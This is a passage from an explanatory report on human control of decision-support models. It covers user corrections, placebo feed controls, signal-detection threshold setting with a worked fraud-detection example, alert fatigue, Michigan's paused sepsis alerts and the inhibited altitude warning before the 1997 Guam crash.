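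Correcting a model can also lower people's opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed people a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes it drew, while others only said whether its classification was right. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Believing that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. All participants thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

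When Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the photographs with texts, the effect disappeared. Participants edited a list of the words that best indicated a text's topic, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion, and they thought the system was improving even though it wasn't. Redrawing a misplaced box probably forces people to look closely at an obvious mistake, whereas editing a word list may feel more like getting the system to agree with them. People who adjusted the student forecasts did not see the correct rank after each forecast, so they too could believe they were improving the result.

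This suggests a risk in asking staff to label a model's errors for retraining. Case workers who regularly mark clear mistakes may form a worse opinion of the model than its accuracy justifies, even if their labels improve it.

### Controls that do nothing

People who want only a little influence might be content with a control that has no effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared in a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied when the settings were present, whether or not they worked. When the feed did not match what viewers had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

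Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They analysed data from 762 people, drawn from a panel that represents American households, who each browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. In the 2018 research, a placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Here, providing a setting raised it by an estimated 0.13 points. The effect remained small in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which copied more features of the original study.

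They also considered four reasons why a fake slider might please people. People might expect it to work and then see what they expected, or they might simply enjoy clicking something. They might value having the slider available, even without using it. The shuffled feed might also be more interesting than one in order of time. The evidence favoured the first explanation. The small benefits appeared among people who used a slider, working or fake, and felt more in control as a result. Only about three in ten people used the slider they were given, and there was little sign that having it available satisfied the rest.

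The experiments bear on the claim that Danish case workers accepted models because they *could* mute them. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a control that people never used had almost no effect on satisfaction. But in the student studies, people committed to the model before adjusting anything, so the prospect of control did affect their choice. The stakes may explain the difference, since someone browsing posts for a minute has little to lose, while participants in the student studies had a bonus that depended on the students' ranks.

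Fake controls would be a bad idea at work, even where they please people. A case worker who believes she has raised a threshold will expect fewer flags and draw conclusions on that basis, although the threshold hasn't changed. If she discovers the deception, she will have good reason to distrust the real controls too.

### Why control might make people more willing

The student studies fit best with a general wish for influence, because people responded to very small amounts of control and wanted it over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found, across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred when it gave them no real control. This makes another general explanation less likely, namely that choosing the adjustable model gives people a false sense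 that they will do better.

Measuring how much accuracy people would give up for influence requires varying both at once. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) does this in three experiments with 841 participants, who compared algorithmic and human decision-makers in financial and romantic settings. The experiments varied how much say participants would keep and how much they would benefit from giving it up. A case worker's position is different, because a less accurate decision usually harms the applicant or patient instead.

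A more practical reason to want control is having information that the model lacks. A case worker may have spoken to the applicant or noticed that a record is out of date. Participants in the student and bicycle experiments had the same information as the model, apart from their general knowledge of schools or the weather. These experiments show that people want control even when they have little extra information, but not how much more they would want it if they had more. They may also understate how much it matters how far people can adjust a forecast. A limit of 2 percentiles might satisfy someone with a vague feeling that a forecast is too high, but it would probably frustrate a benefits officer who knows that the model is using last year's income.

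Control could also change how people assign blame. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users held themselves responsible when an adjustable feed disappointed them, so people who adjust a model may blame it less for the result. This might partly explain why participants in the third student study thought more highly of the model, relative to themselves, after adjusting its forecasts. At work, responsibility could make control more or less attractive. An official who signs the decision may insist on being able to overrule the model, or she may prefer not to have that power because a mistake made after overruling it will look like her own. The student and bicycle experiments cannot show how responsibility affects the appeal of control at work, because a mistake cost participants only part of a small bonus.

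### From paid volunteers to employees

Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers to let employees adjust a model within limits instead of asking them to accept or reject it outright. The advice is sensible, but their participants were in a very different position from employees. They knew the model's average error before they chose, had no colleagues to consult and had no reason to worry that the model would replace them. The longest test of continued use was a second round of 10 forecasts in the same session. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

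Employees also often have no choice about whether to use a tool. If they must consult it, control cannot raise the share who do, but it may affect how satisfied they are and how closely they follow the advice. The satisfaction results from the third student study are probably the most relevant to such a workplace, because the researchers assigned participants to a method instead of letting them choose. But in that study too, people who could change the model's forecasts without limit made less accurate forecasts than those who had to accept them.

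These experiments also provide little evidence about muting. In the first two student studies, participants who could not change the model's forecasts could still reject the model for the whole task, which is close to muting it from the start. Between half and two-thirds of them did so. Letting participants make slight changes to the forecasts led more of them to use the model.

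## What moving a threshold does, and whether users can set it well

A threshold applies to many cases, including future ones, unlike the adjustable forecasts in the student studies. Signal detection theory offers a way to calculate whether moving the threshold is an improvement.

### Two overlapping groups of scores

The theory dates from the 1940s. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies it to alerts and the people who receive them. Its simplest form assumes that the scores within each group of cases follow a normal distribution, or bell-shaped curve. Suppose a model scores companies for signs of fraud. Fraudulent companies have a higher average score than honest ones, but the two curves overlap.

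The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. The curves coincide when d′ is 0, which makes the scores useless, and barely overlap when it is 4.

The threshold is a line across both curves. The share of fraudulent companies to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share of honest ones to the right is the false alarm rate. Moving the line right lowers both rates and moving it left raises both, but d′ stays the same.

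Researchers can estimate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The sepsis model's two rates at the University of Michigan, 60% and about 17%, give a d′ of about 1.2. This value is approximate because real scores rarely follow a normal curve closely.

### The rule for choosing a threshold

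Choosing a threshold is easiest when the model's scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the companies given a 10% probability of fraud, about 10% turn out to be fraudulent.

Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a miss C_M, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a company has a probability p of being fraudulent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because the flag is a mistake only if the company is honest. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

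p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it should be 1 in 51, or about 2%. Of every 100 companies that score exactly 2%, two are dishonest, and missing them would do as much harm as 100 needless reviews. Reviewing all 100 is slightly better, since it means only 98 needless reviews. Many people would still find the threshold strangely low, because those 98 companies are honest.

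The same rule can be used to work out how bad a false alarm would have to be, relative to a miss, to justify an existing threshold. With calibrated scores, the guidance threshold of 0.7 imagined earlier for the Danish fraud model would make sense only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss, or if the agency had too few people to review more cases.

Many models' scores are not calibrated. A sepsis score of 20, for example, probably indicated different levels of risk at different hospitals, since each needed its own threshold to catch the same share of cases. With scores like these, an organisation also has to know how common the event is. The best threshold is then the score at which

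β = ((1 − P) ÷ P) × (C_FA ÷ C_M)

P is the share of all cases that need action. β is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely a particular score is among cases that need action as among the rest. The threshold should therefore rise if cases that need action become rarer or each false alarm does more harm, and fall if each miss does more harm.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 company registrations, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model has a d′ of 2, with scores that average 0 for honest companies and 2 for fraudulent ones. Reviewers judge every flagged case correctly, so a false alarm leads only to one needless review. A missed fraud does as much harm as 50 needless reviews.

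In this example β is 49 ÷ 50, or 0.98, so the best threshold is a score that is almost equally likely in both groups. That score is 0.99, just below the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The table compares this threshold with two higher ones. Its last column expresses the harm from errors as an equivalent number of needless reviews, calculated from unrounded counts.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Total cost |
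|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 169 | 31 | 1,579 | 10% | 3,140 |
| 1.5 | 138 | 62 | 655 | 17% | 3,740 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 138 | 61 | 50% | 6,980 |

Suppose the agency starts with a threshold of 1.5 and its reviewers, tired of false alarms, raise it to 2.5. False alarms fall by about 90%, and the share of flags that are correct rises from about one in six to half. The reviewers would reasonably feel that the model had improved. But missed frauds rise from 62 to 138, and the total cost nearly doubles. By its own measure of costs, the agency should have lowered the threshold, which would have made the flags even less reliable than they were at 1.5.

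A badly set threshold can still be better than none. If the agency muted the model and had no other way to find fraud, it would miss all 200 cases at a cost of 10,000. Reviewing every company would cost 9,800.

Small mistakes in setting the threshold also add little to the total cost, which stays within about 4% of the minimum anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. An agency can therefore let staff move the threshold a short distance from a good starting point without much risk, although the safe range would differ for another model or another set of costs. Improving the model would reduce the total cost far more than perfecting the threshold. With a d′ of 3 and the best threshold for it, the total cost would fall from 3,140 to about 1,320.

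The example depends heavily on the assumption that a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless review. If it cost only five times as much, the best threshold would be about 2.1, and 2.5 would be a better setting than 1.5. Reviewers who want fewer flags may therefore be right if misses are less serious than management believes. Disagreement over the threshold may really be about these costs, which cannot be determined from the model.

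### How well people set thresholds in experiments

Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people can choose good thresholds. The participants were industrial engineering students, who already knew something about quality control. In the first experiment, 72 students used a warning system to decide whether to produce or discard simulated products. The system showed red for a product that might be faulty and green for one that was probably intact. Students had no other information about each product, so their results depended largely on the threshold they chose for the warnings.

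Before each batch of 40 products, the students learned what share would be faulty, either 15% or 85%, and how many points they would lose for each type of error. In some batches they lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. They lost no points for correct decisions. Students could change the threshold after every 10 products, and after every decision they learned whether they had been right.

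The experiment varied the extra information students saw while comparing possible thresholds. One group saw none. Another saw the system's diagnostic values, which are the chances of a warning for a faulty product and for an intact one. The third saw its predictive values, which are the chances that a product is faulty after a red signal and intact after a green one.

The next table compares the best possible settings with the average settings of the two groups that had extra information. Settings are given as the natural logarithm of β. At zero, the threshold is the measurement that is equally likely for a faulty and an intact product, and higher numbers mean fewer warnings.

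| Faulty products | More costly error | Best setting | Average with predictive values | Average with diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

On average, students moved the threshold in the right direction, but usually not far enough. Psychologists call this common result "sluggish beta". Reversing the two penalties should have moved the threshold by 1.7 units, but across all the students it moved by less than 0.5, and this did not improve with practice.

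Predictive values helped students respond to the share of faulty products. When that share changed, the best setting moved by 3.5 units. Students with predictive values moved theirs by about 3.6, and students with diagnostic values by only about 1.2. Students with predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students who had no extra information. They did not spend longer choosing, so greater effort is unlikely to explain the difference. But they barely moved the threshold when the penalties for false alarms and misses were swapped.

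The second experiment, with 57 students, confirmed this weakness. When the penalties changed in a way that should have lowered the threshold by 2.6 units, students with predictive values lowered it by only 0.9. They still scored better than students with no extra information, and this time students with diagnostic values did too.

When the researchers asked these students how they had chosen, many said they had aimed for about 95% on one of the two percentages they saw and about 85% on the other. But the best threshold sometimes produces a percentage well below these targets. The published rates imply that when 15% of products were faulty and false alarms were costly, the best setting would have caught only about 58% of the faulty ones. Students who could see the hit rate chose settings that caught 78% on average.

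This habit would be very costly in the fraud example, where only 10% of the flags are correct at the best threshold. A reviewer who insisted that 80% be correct would need a threshold of about 3.3 and would catch only about 20 of the 200 frauds. The total cost would be about 9,020, nearly as high as with the model muted. Botzer and colleagues expect users to make this kind of mistake when faults are very rare, so they limit their recommendation of predictive values. An employer that shows staff the share of correct flags should therefore also show them the estimated number of misses and the total cost at each setting.

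Botzer and colleagues also describe a more encouraging 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen. Participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. Mistakes near the best setting may have hurt their performance only slightly, as they would in the fraud example. Even so, Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold and setting it automatically wherever possible.

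### Missing feedback on unflagged cases

The students knew how common faults were and what each error cost, and they found out about every fault they missed. Case workers seldom have any of this information.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analyse when users can set a threshold correctly. They argue that the correct setting is hard to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms, and that the necessary information is hard to collect. They conclude that users are unlikely to choose adequate settings. The analysis is theoretical, so it does not show how often employees set thresholds badly, but the fraud example illustrates the problem.

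At a threshold of 1.5, reviewers deal with nearly five false alarms for every fraud they find. They know about each false alarm because they have spent time on it. The 62 missed frauds are among about 9,200 companies that nobody reviews, roughly one in every 149. Some may never be discovered. Others may be discovered months later, when a creditor complains or another authority investigates, but by then few people are likely to connect them with a change in the threshold.

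When the threshold is lowered, reviewers see new cases and soon learn whether they were worth their time, but raising it hides cases along with most of the evidence about whether hiding them was a mistake. A team that responds only to what it sees will therefore find many more reasons to raise the threshold than to lower it.

Staff can look for missed cases by reviewing a random sample of unflagged ones, but when the events are rare, the sample must be large to be informative. If the agency checked 300 unflagged companies, it would find two frauds on average with the threshold at 1.5 and about four with it at 2.5. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. About one time in eight, the sample at 1.5 would contain no fraud, and the team might conclude that the model missed nothing.

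Checking cases just below the threshold is more efficient. About 930 companies score between 1.0 and 1.5, and they include 30 of the 62 missed frauds. Reviewing them would show that the threshold was worth lowering, since the 30 frauds would cost as much as 1,500 needless reviews and finding them takes about 900 such reviews. But these checks would miss frauds that the model scores very low. A change in the type of business used for fraud, like the one the Danish case worker noticed, could produce such scores, so an agency would also need some random checks.

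### Why one setting may not suit everyone

The formula assumes everyone responds to a flag in the same way. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested whether the best threshold depends on the user's ability and the difficulty of the task. They asked 47 people, mostly students, to correct spelling mistakes in four passages of about 650 words using a simulated spell-checker. It highlighted suspicious words in red but did not suggest corrections.

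Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive version of the tool, and another pair with a more selective version. The researchers presented these as two different tools. In each easy passage, the sensitive version highlighted all 13 misspelled words but also nine correct ones. The selective version highlighted only three correct words but missed six misspelled ones. Both versions therefore made nine errors, but of different kinds. The difficult passages followed the same pattern, with 12 errors from each version.

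On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version than with the selective one, but on difficult passages the choice made almost no difference to them. The weaker editors did better with the selective version on easy passages and with the sensitive version on difficult ones. No single threshold was best for everyone, or even for the weaker editors on both kinds of text.

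The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Gadala and colleagues tested the combined effect of ability and threshold separately for easy and difficult passages, using two measures of ability and two ways of counting errors. Only one of these eight tests was statistically significant. When they added difficulty to the analysis, three of four tests were significant and the fourth came close. One measure of ability was the total number of errors a person left in the same four passages, so it was not independent of the result. The other measure came from a separate dictation test.

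The direction of the effect would also be hard to predict for another tool. Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with a collision alert for cars. Novice drivers often overlook danger, which is a reason to give them a more sensitive alert than experts. But they may also brake suddenly at a false alarm that an expert would ignore, which favors a less sensitive alert. Only tests with real users can show which effect is larger, and the result might be the opposite on wet roads.

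The study gives employers no reason to assume that staff can choose the threshold that suits them best. After the editing tasks, 35 participants said which version they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to prefer the version they had made fewer errors with (p = 0.23). Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the choice made a bigger difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to choose well.

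This complicates the argument for letting each case worker set their own threshold. People may well need different settings, but they may not find the right one themselves. Gadala and colleagues suggest that suppliers and employers instead test each tool on representative users and tasks, then use the results to write guidelines. Such tests seem feasible for a hospital system with hundreds of users, but would be much harder for a tool that six people use in one office.

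### Setting the threshold for the person and the model together

The best threshold for a model on its own may not be the best when a person acts on its flags. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated monitors in places such as flight decks and power plant control rooms. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor itself the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this would not give the best performance for the monitor and operator together. They argued that designers could make large gains by taking the operator's workload into account.

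The fraud example shows how this can happen if we drop its assumption that reviewers are perfect. People may examine flags less carefully when most are false. Suppose reviewers recognise only 70% of the flagged frauds at a threshold of 0.99, which produces nearly 1,750 flags, but 95% at 1.5, which produces about 790. The total cost is then about 5,670 at 0.99 and 4,090 at 1.5. The 0.99 threshold, which was best with perfect reviewers, is now the worse of the two, although the model and the cost of an error haven't changed.

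Staff who ask for a higher threshold may therefore be accounting for how they work under pressure, which the developers' calculation leaves out. Their request is reasonable if fewer flags would let them judge each one much better. An employer can check this by measuring how many real cases reviewers recognise at each setting, not just how many the model flags.

People who can also examine cases independently have their own threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they act. Meyer and Kuchar show that such people should act on weaker evidence than usual after an alert and require stronger evidence than usual when there is no alert. How far their threshold should shift depends only on how informative the alert is.

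In one of their examples, the person and the alert each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. If the event has a 50% chance of occurring, a person working alone should catch 88% of events and act needlessly in 58% of the other cases. With the alert, and with their own threshold adjusted correctly, the person would still catch 88% but would act needlessly in only 45%. The best personal threshold depends on the alert's threshold, and vice versa, so a designer has to choose the two together. If case workers have learned how much a flag means and somebody then moves the model's threshold, their usual way of responding to flags will no longer be right for the new setting.

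The benefit of combining a person with an alert is also limited. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an alert with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. If the alert's d′ is 2, the best possible total is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. They assume that the person and the alert have independent information. In practice both often use the same records, so the benefit is probably smaller. Experiments also show that people tend to give good alerts too little weight and useless ones too much. An organisation could therefore put a lot of effort into finding the best threshold when either the person or the alert adds little.

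Some researchers train models to account for how people respond to their output. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes a method that trains a model to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions instead of the accuracy of its predictions. The method assumes that users accept the output without further thought whenever the model is confident, but case workers may not do this.

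A lower threshold can also make sense when a person reviews the model's flags. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who look for brief disruptions in overnight sleep recordings. The researchers set the model's threshold at 0.11, although 0.29 would have produced the best score on a standard measure that gives equal weight to the share of events caught and the share of flags that are correct. They chose the lower threshold because clinicians can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice an event the model missed.

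Both the model and the professionals who used it did significantly better than professionals working alone, judged by the clinical standard the model was trained on. The study did not compare thresholds, so it can't show whether the low setting contributed to this. Four of the eight participants would have preferred a higher threshold, but six opposed adding a slider to adjust it, so at least two of those who preferred a higher threshold also opposed the slider.

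## Ignored alerts and muted models

Staff who cannot change a threshold can still reduce the work false alarms cause by paying less attention to alerts. A nurse who used to go straight to the patient may start finishing her current task first. Later she may glance at the chart and go only if something else worries her. Eventually she may clear the alert without reading it, or join colleagues in asking the hospital to turn it off.

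Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond less to alerts after seeing many that were false or unhelpful. If only 13% of sepsis flags are correct, as at the University of Michigan in the 2026 study, a nurse may be right to finish giving another patient's medicine before responding to one. But because all the flags look the same on her screen, she may also delay responding to the few that need immediate attention.

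An ignored alert stays on the screen, where a colleague may notice it. But once someone has muted the model, people who don't know about the mute may see no alerts and assume that the model has found nothing.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Researchers who study warnings use Meyer's distinction between two kinds of dependence on them. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance on silence means assuming all is well when none does. False alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance on silence, so lowering a threshold makes people less inclined to respond to each alert but more willing to do other work between alerts.

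*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested how these effects balance out. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the aircraft. A small display in the corner showed other aircraft, with a new one every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to pick out those that would come within three nautical miles. An alert helped them but was right only about 75% of the time.

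Twelve pilots had an alert that produced as many misses as false alarms. In a second experiment, 12 other pilots had a lower-threshold alert that produced four false alarms for every miss. The error counts below are for the simple on/off version of the alert.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Pilots' sensitivity in detecting conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
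| Average tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

Although both alerts made 20 errors, pilots with the lower threshold detected conflicts much more accurately and kept the cursor about 11% closer to its target. They responded more slowly when the tracking task was easy, but not overall. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are justified because misses are so serious. They think tracking was better because pilots who expected the alert to catch most conflicts could rely on its silence and keep their eyes on the flying task.

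The improvement in detection is harder to explain. The alert was only slightly more sensitive in the second experiment, with a d′ of 1.54 instead of 1.33. Responding later would have let pilots see more of the other aircraft's path, but they did not respond later overall. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so the second group may have been better at the task.

Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to much lower thresholds. About 70% of the alerts were correct even at the lower setting, and more than half of the aircraft were on a conflict course. Sepsis, fraud and real-world aircraft conflicts are all far rarer, so most alerts for them may be false. People may then stop complying with alerts altogether.

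The experiments also tested an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases, which should have helped pilots decide when to interrupt their flying. It had no general benefit, and it made tracking slightly worse in the first experiment. Telling staff how confident a model is may therefore not be enough to offset frequent interruptions.

### Pilots who followed their own judgement

People also fail to comply with alerts because they look at the situation and reach a different conclusion. Pritchett and Hansman (1997) studied this in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*. Eighteen airline pilots flew simulated landings while another aircraft approached a parallel runway and sometimes turned towards them. In two-thirds of the landings, the pilots received commands to climb or descend from a system based on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system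 used on airliners.

The pilots did not follow about 40% of these instructions, under a strict standard that required them to begin within five seconds and to climb or descend firmly enough. Many pilots turned, which was not part of the instruction, and those who did were less likely to climb or descend as instructed.

Near misses were least common when pilots followed the displayed instruction. But pilots who saw an instruction and did something else still tended to keep a safer distance than pilots who saw no instruction, so the alert was useful as a prompt even when pilots rejected its advice.

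Each pilot flew some of the landings with more detailed displays of the other aircraft's position. The pilots strongly preferred these to the standard display, but followed fewer instructions and had more near misses when using them. The extra detail may have given them more reasons to disagree with the system without improving their own judgement.

In a follow-up experiment without alerts, participants seemed to react mainly to how far to the side the other aircraft was, which may explain why people disagree with alerts. A good warning system also uses the other aircraft's speed and direction, because an aircraft turning in sharply can be dangerous while it still looks far away. A correct warning about that aircraft will seem premature to someone judging by distance.

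In a third experiment, Pritchett and Hansman tested whether showing people the system's criteria would help. They compared two warning rules. The simple one gave an alert whenever the other aircraft came within 1,350 feet to the side. The advanced one calculated whether the aircraft was in a position from which it might cause a collision. Some displays drew the boundary for one of these rules, so participants could see what would trigger an alert.

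Participants' reactions moved closer to whichever rule the display showed. When it showed the advanced rule, they correctly detected slightly more impending collisions, but the evidence for this improvement was weak (p < 0.10). With every display, they still reacted too late in some cases. None of the 12 participants were airline crew and three had no flying experience, so the result does not show that displaying the criteria would make airline pilots comply more often.

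Still, the finding differs from that of the bicycle experiment, where charts of a model's workings barely affected how many people chose it. An explanation may do little to make people want a model but help them respond at the right time, especially if it shows how close a case is to triggering an alert.

The advanced rule itself reduced false alarms more directly. In one harmless scenario, the simple rule gave a false alarm every time and the advanced rule 46% of the time, although in another harmless scenario both nearly always gave one. In the most urgent dangerous scenario, the advanced rule warned about 12 seconds before a collision, compared with nine for the simple rule. A better model can thus reduce false alarms without delaying warnings of real danger.

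### Reading override rates in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate orders and drugs that interact badly. A doctor who places the order anyway overrides the warning. Hospitals can easily count these overrides, but a high count may mean that doctors have stopped reading the warnings or that most warnings are unnecessary.

Suppose doctors override 90 of every 100 warnings, and reviewers who check the patients' records judge 75 of those overrides appropriate. Then at least 75 of the 100 warnings should not have changed the doctor's order. The other 15 overrides put patients at risk, and the hospital could not have found them from the override rate alone.

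Reviewing overrides by type of warning can also show which types to mute. If 60 of the 75 appropriate overrides came from a duplicate-order warning that almost never improved a prescription, switching it off would remove more than half of all the warnings, and doctors would still see the allergy warnings.

Alerts that predict an illness are harder to review, because the outcome depends on what clinicians do next. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This suggests that ignoring a good alert can lead to deaths. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have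 differed in other ways. For example, wards that responded late may have been busier.

Hospitals find it difficult to get the number of alerts right. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, reports on research with 21 hospital leaders at 15 American medical centres. The major barriers they named to introducing sepsis tools included tuning alerts, fitting the tools into clinical work and getting clinicians to accept them. Machine-learning models met with more distrust and confusion than tools based on simple rules.

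### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

At the University of Michigan, the original Epic Sepsis Model gave an alert when a patient's score reached 6. The hospital operations committee had chosen this threshold from the vendor's recommended range of 5 to 8. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

The first evidence came from nurses. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's health system, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed its committee on clinical AI, as saying that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The committee, rather than the nurses, decided to take the model out of use.

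In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to data shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 had changed how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis, so a model that had learned the old relationship would raise alerts for patients who had a viral infection instead.

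The nurses were right that alerts had become more common. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, mostly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. For a nurse with five patients, this would mean going from about one alert every two days to about one a day.

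However, the increase in alerts does not necessarily mean that the alerts got worse, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and might have needed more of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear from their results how much of the increase was due to data shift. Singh co-wrote both papers and chaired the committee, so the published account comes partly from someone involved in the decision.

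The pause could have been reasonable even if the alerts were accurate. Staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. But neither paper reports whether staff took longer to recognise sepsis while the alerts were off, so it is unknown whether the pause did any harm.

The alerts evidently returned, because the hospital later moved them to the new version of the model, but neither paper gives a date for their return. Before the move, a larger evaluation had found a problem that the pandemic could not easily explain.

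In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020 to test whether the model identified sepsis before clinicians suspected it. Their signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis.

The table shows how the results changed depending on which scores were counted. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

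| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of flags that were correct | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had ordered anything, the model was no better than guessing. Only 5% of its flags were correct, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy came from flagging patients whom clinicians were already testing or treating, so nurses would have had good reason to find even many of its correct alerts unhelpful.

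This evaluation was demanding because clinicians sometimes order a lactate test on a slight suspicion, and the model has less information early in a stay. Even so, the results suggest that the model already had a serious weakness before the pandemic drew attention to it. If the hospital had waited for its usual patients to return and then switched the alerts back on, the weakness would have remained.

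### The altitude warning at Guam

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul hit high ground about three miles from the airport in the US territory of Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which uses radar to alert air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low so they can warn its crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had deliberately inhibited the system.

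Accounts of the reason differ slightly. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a page on the accident, refers to "reliability concerns". FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that controllers had turned off the audible alarm because of nuisance alerts. Both accounts fit a system that gave too many warnings for people to take seriously.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and to the first officer and flight engineer's failure to check what he was doing. It listed four contributing factors: the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning system, and the FAA's failure to manage that system adequately. The FAA page's summary includes the inhibition but not the poor management.

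That omission matters because inhibiting an unreliable warning can be a sensible temporary measure. Managing the inhibition would have meant finding out why the warning produced nuisance alerts, repairing it and giving controllers another way to notice a low aircraft. A working alarm would have given the controller a reason to call the crew, although they might not have climbed in time.

The glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down at the correct angle, was also out of service that night. Turning off a warning is riskier when the people it protects have lost another safeguard, and the person who turns it off may not know about that loss. At the Danish agency, the other models keep running when one is muted, but they can replace it only if they check for the same kind of fault.

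The Guam system's alerts went to controllers, but crews depended on them too. Controllers who know that an alarm is off can watch altitudes more closely, but a crew that doesn't know may take the controller's silence as a sign that its altitude is safe. An organisation that mutes a model therefore needs to tell everyone who relies on its alerts, including people who never see them.

### When muting leads to repair

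Having a good reason to mute a system does not ensure that anyone will fix the problem. The Danish Business Authority, the University of Michigan and the FAA all had such a reason. In Denmark, the faulty model went back to the lab for retraining. In Michigan, muting relieved the nurses and gave the committee a chance to investigate. At Guam, the warning was still inhibited on the night of the crash.

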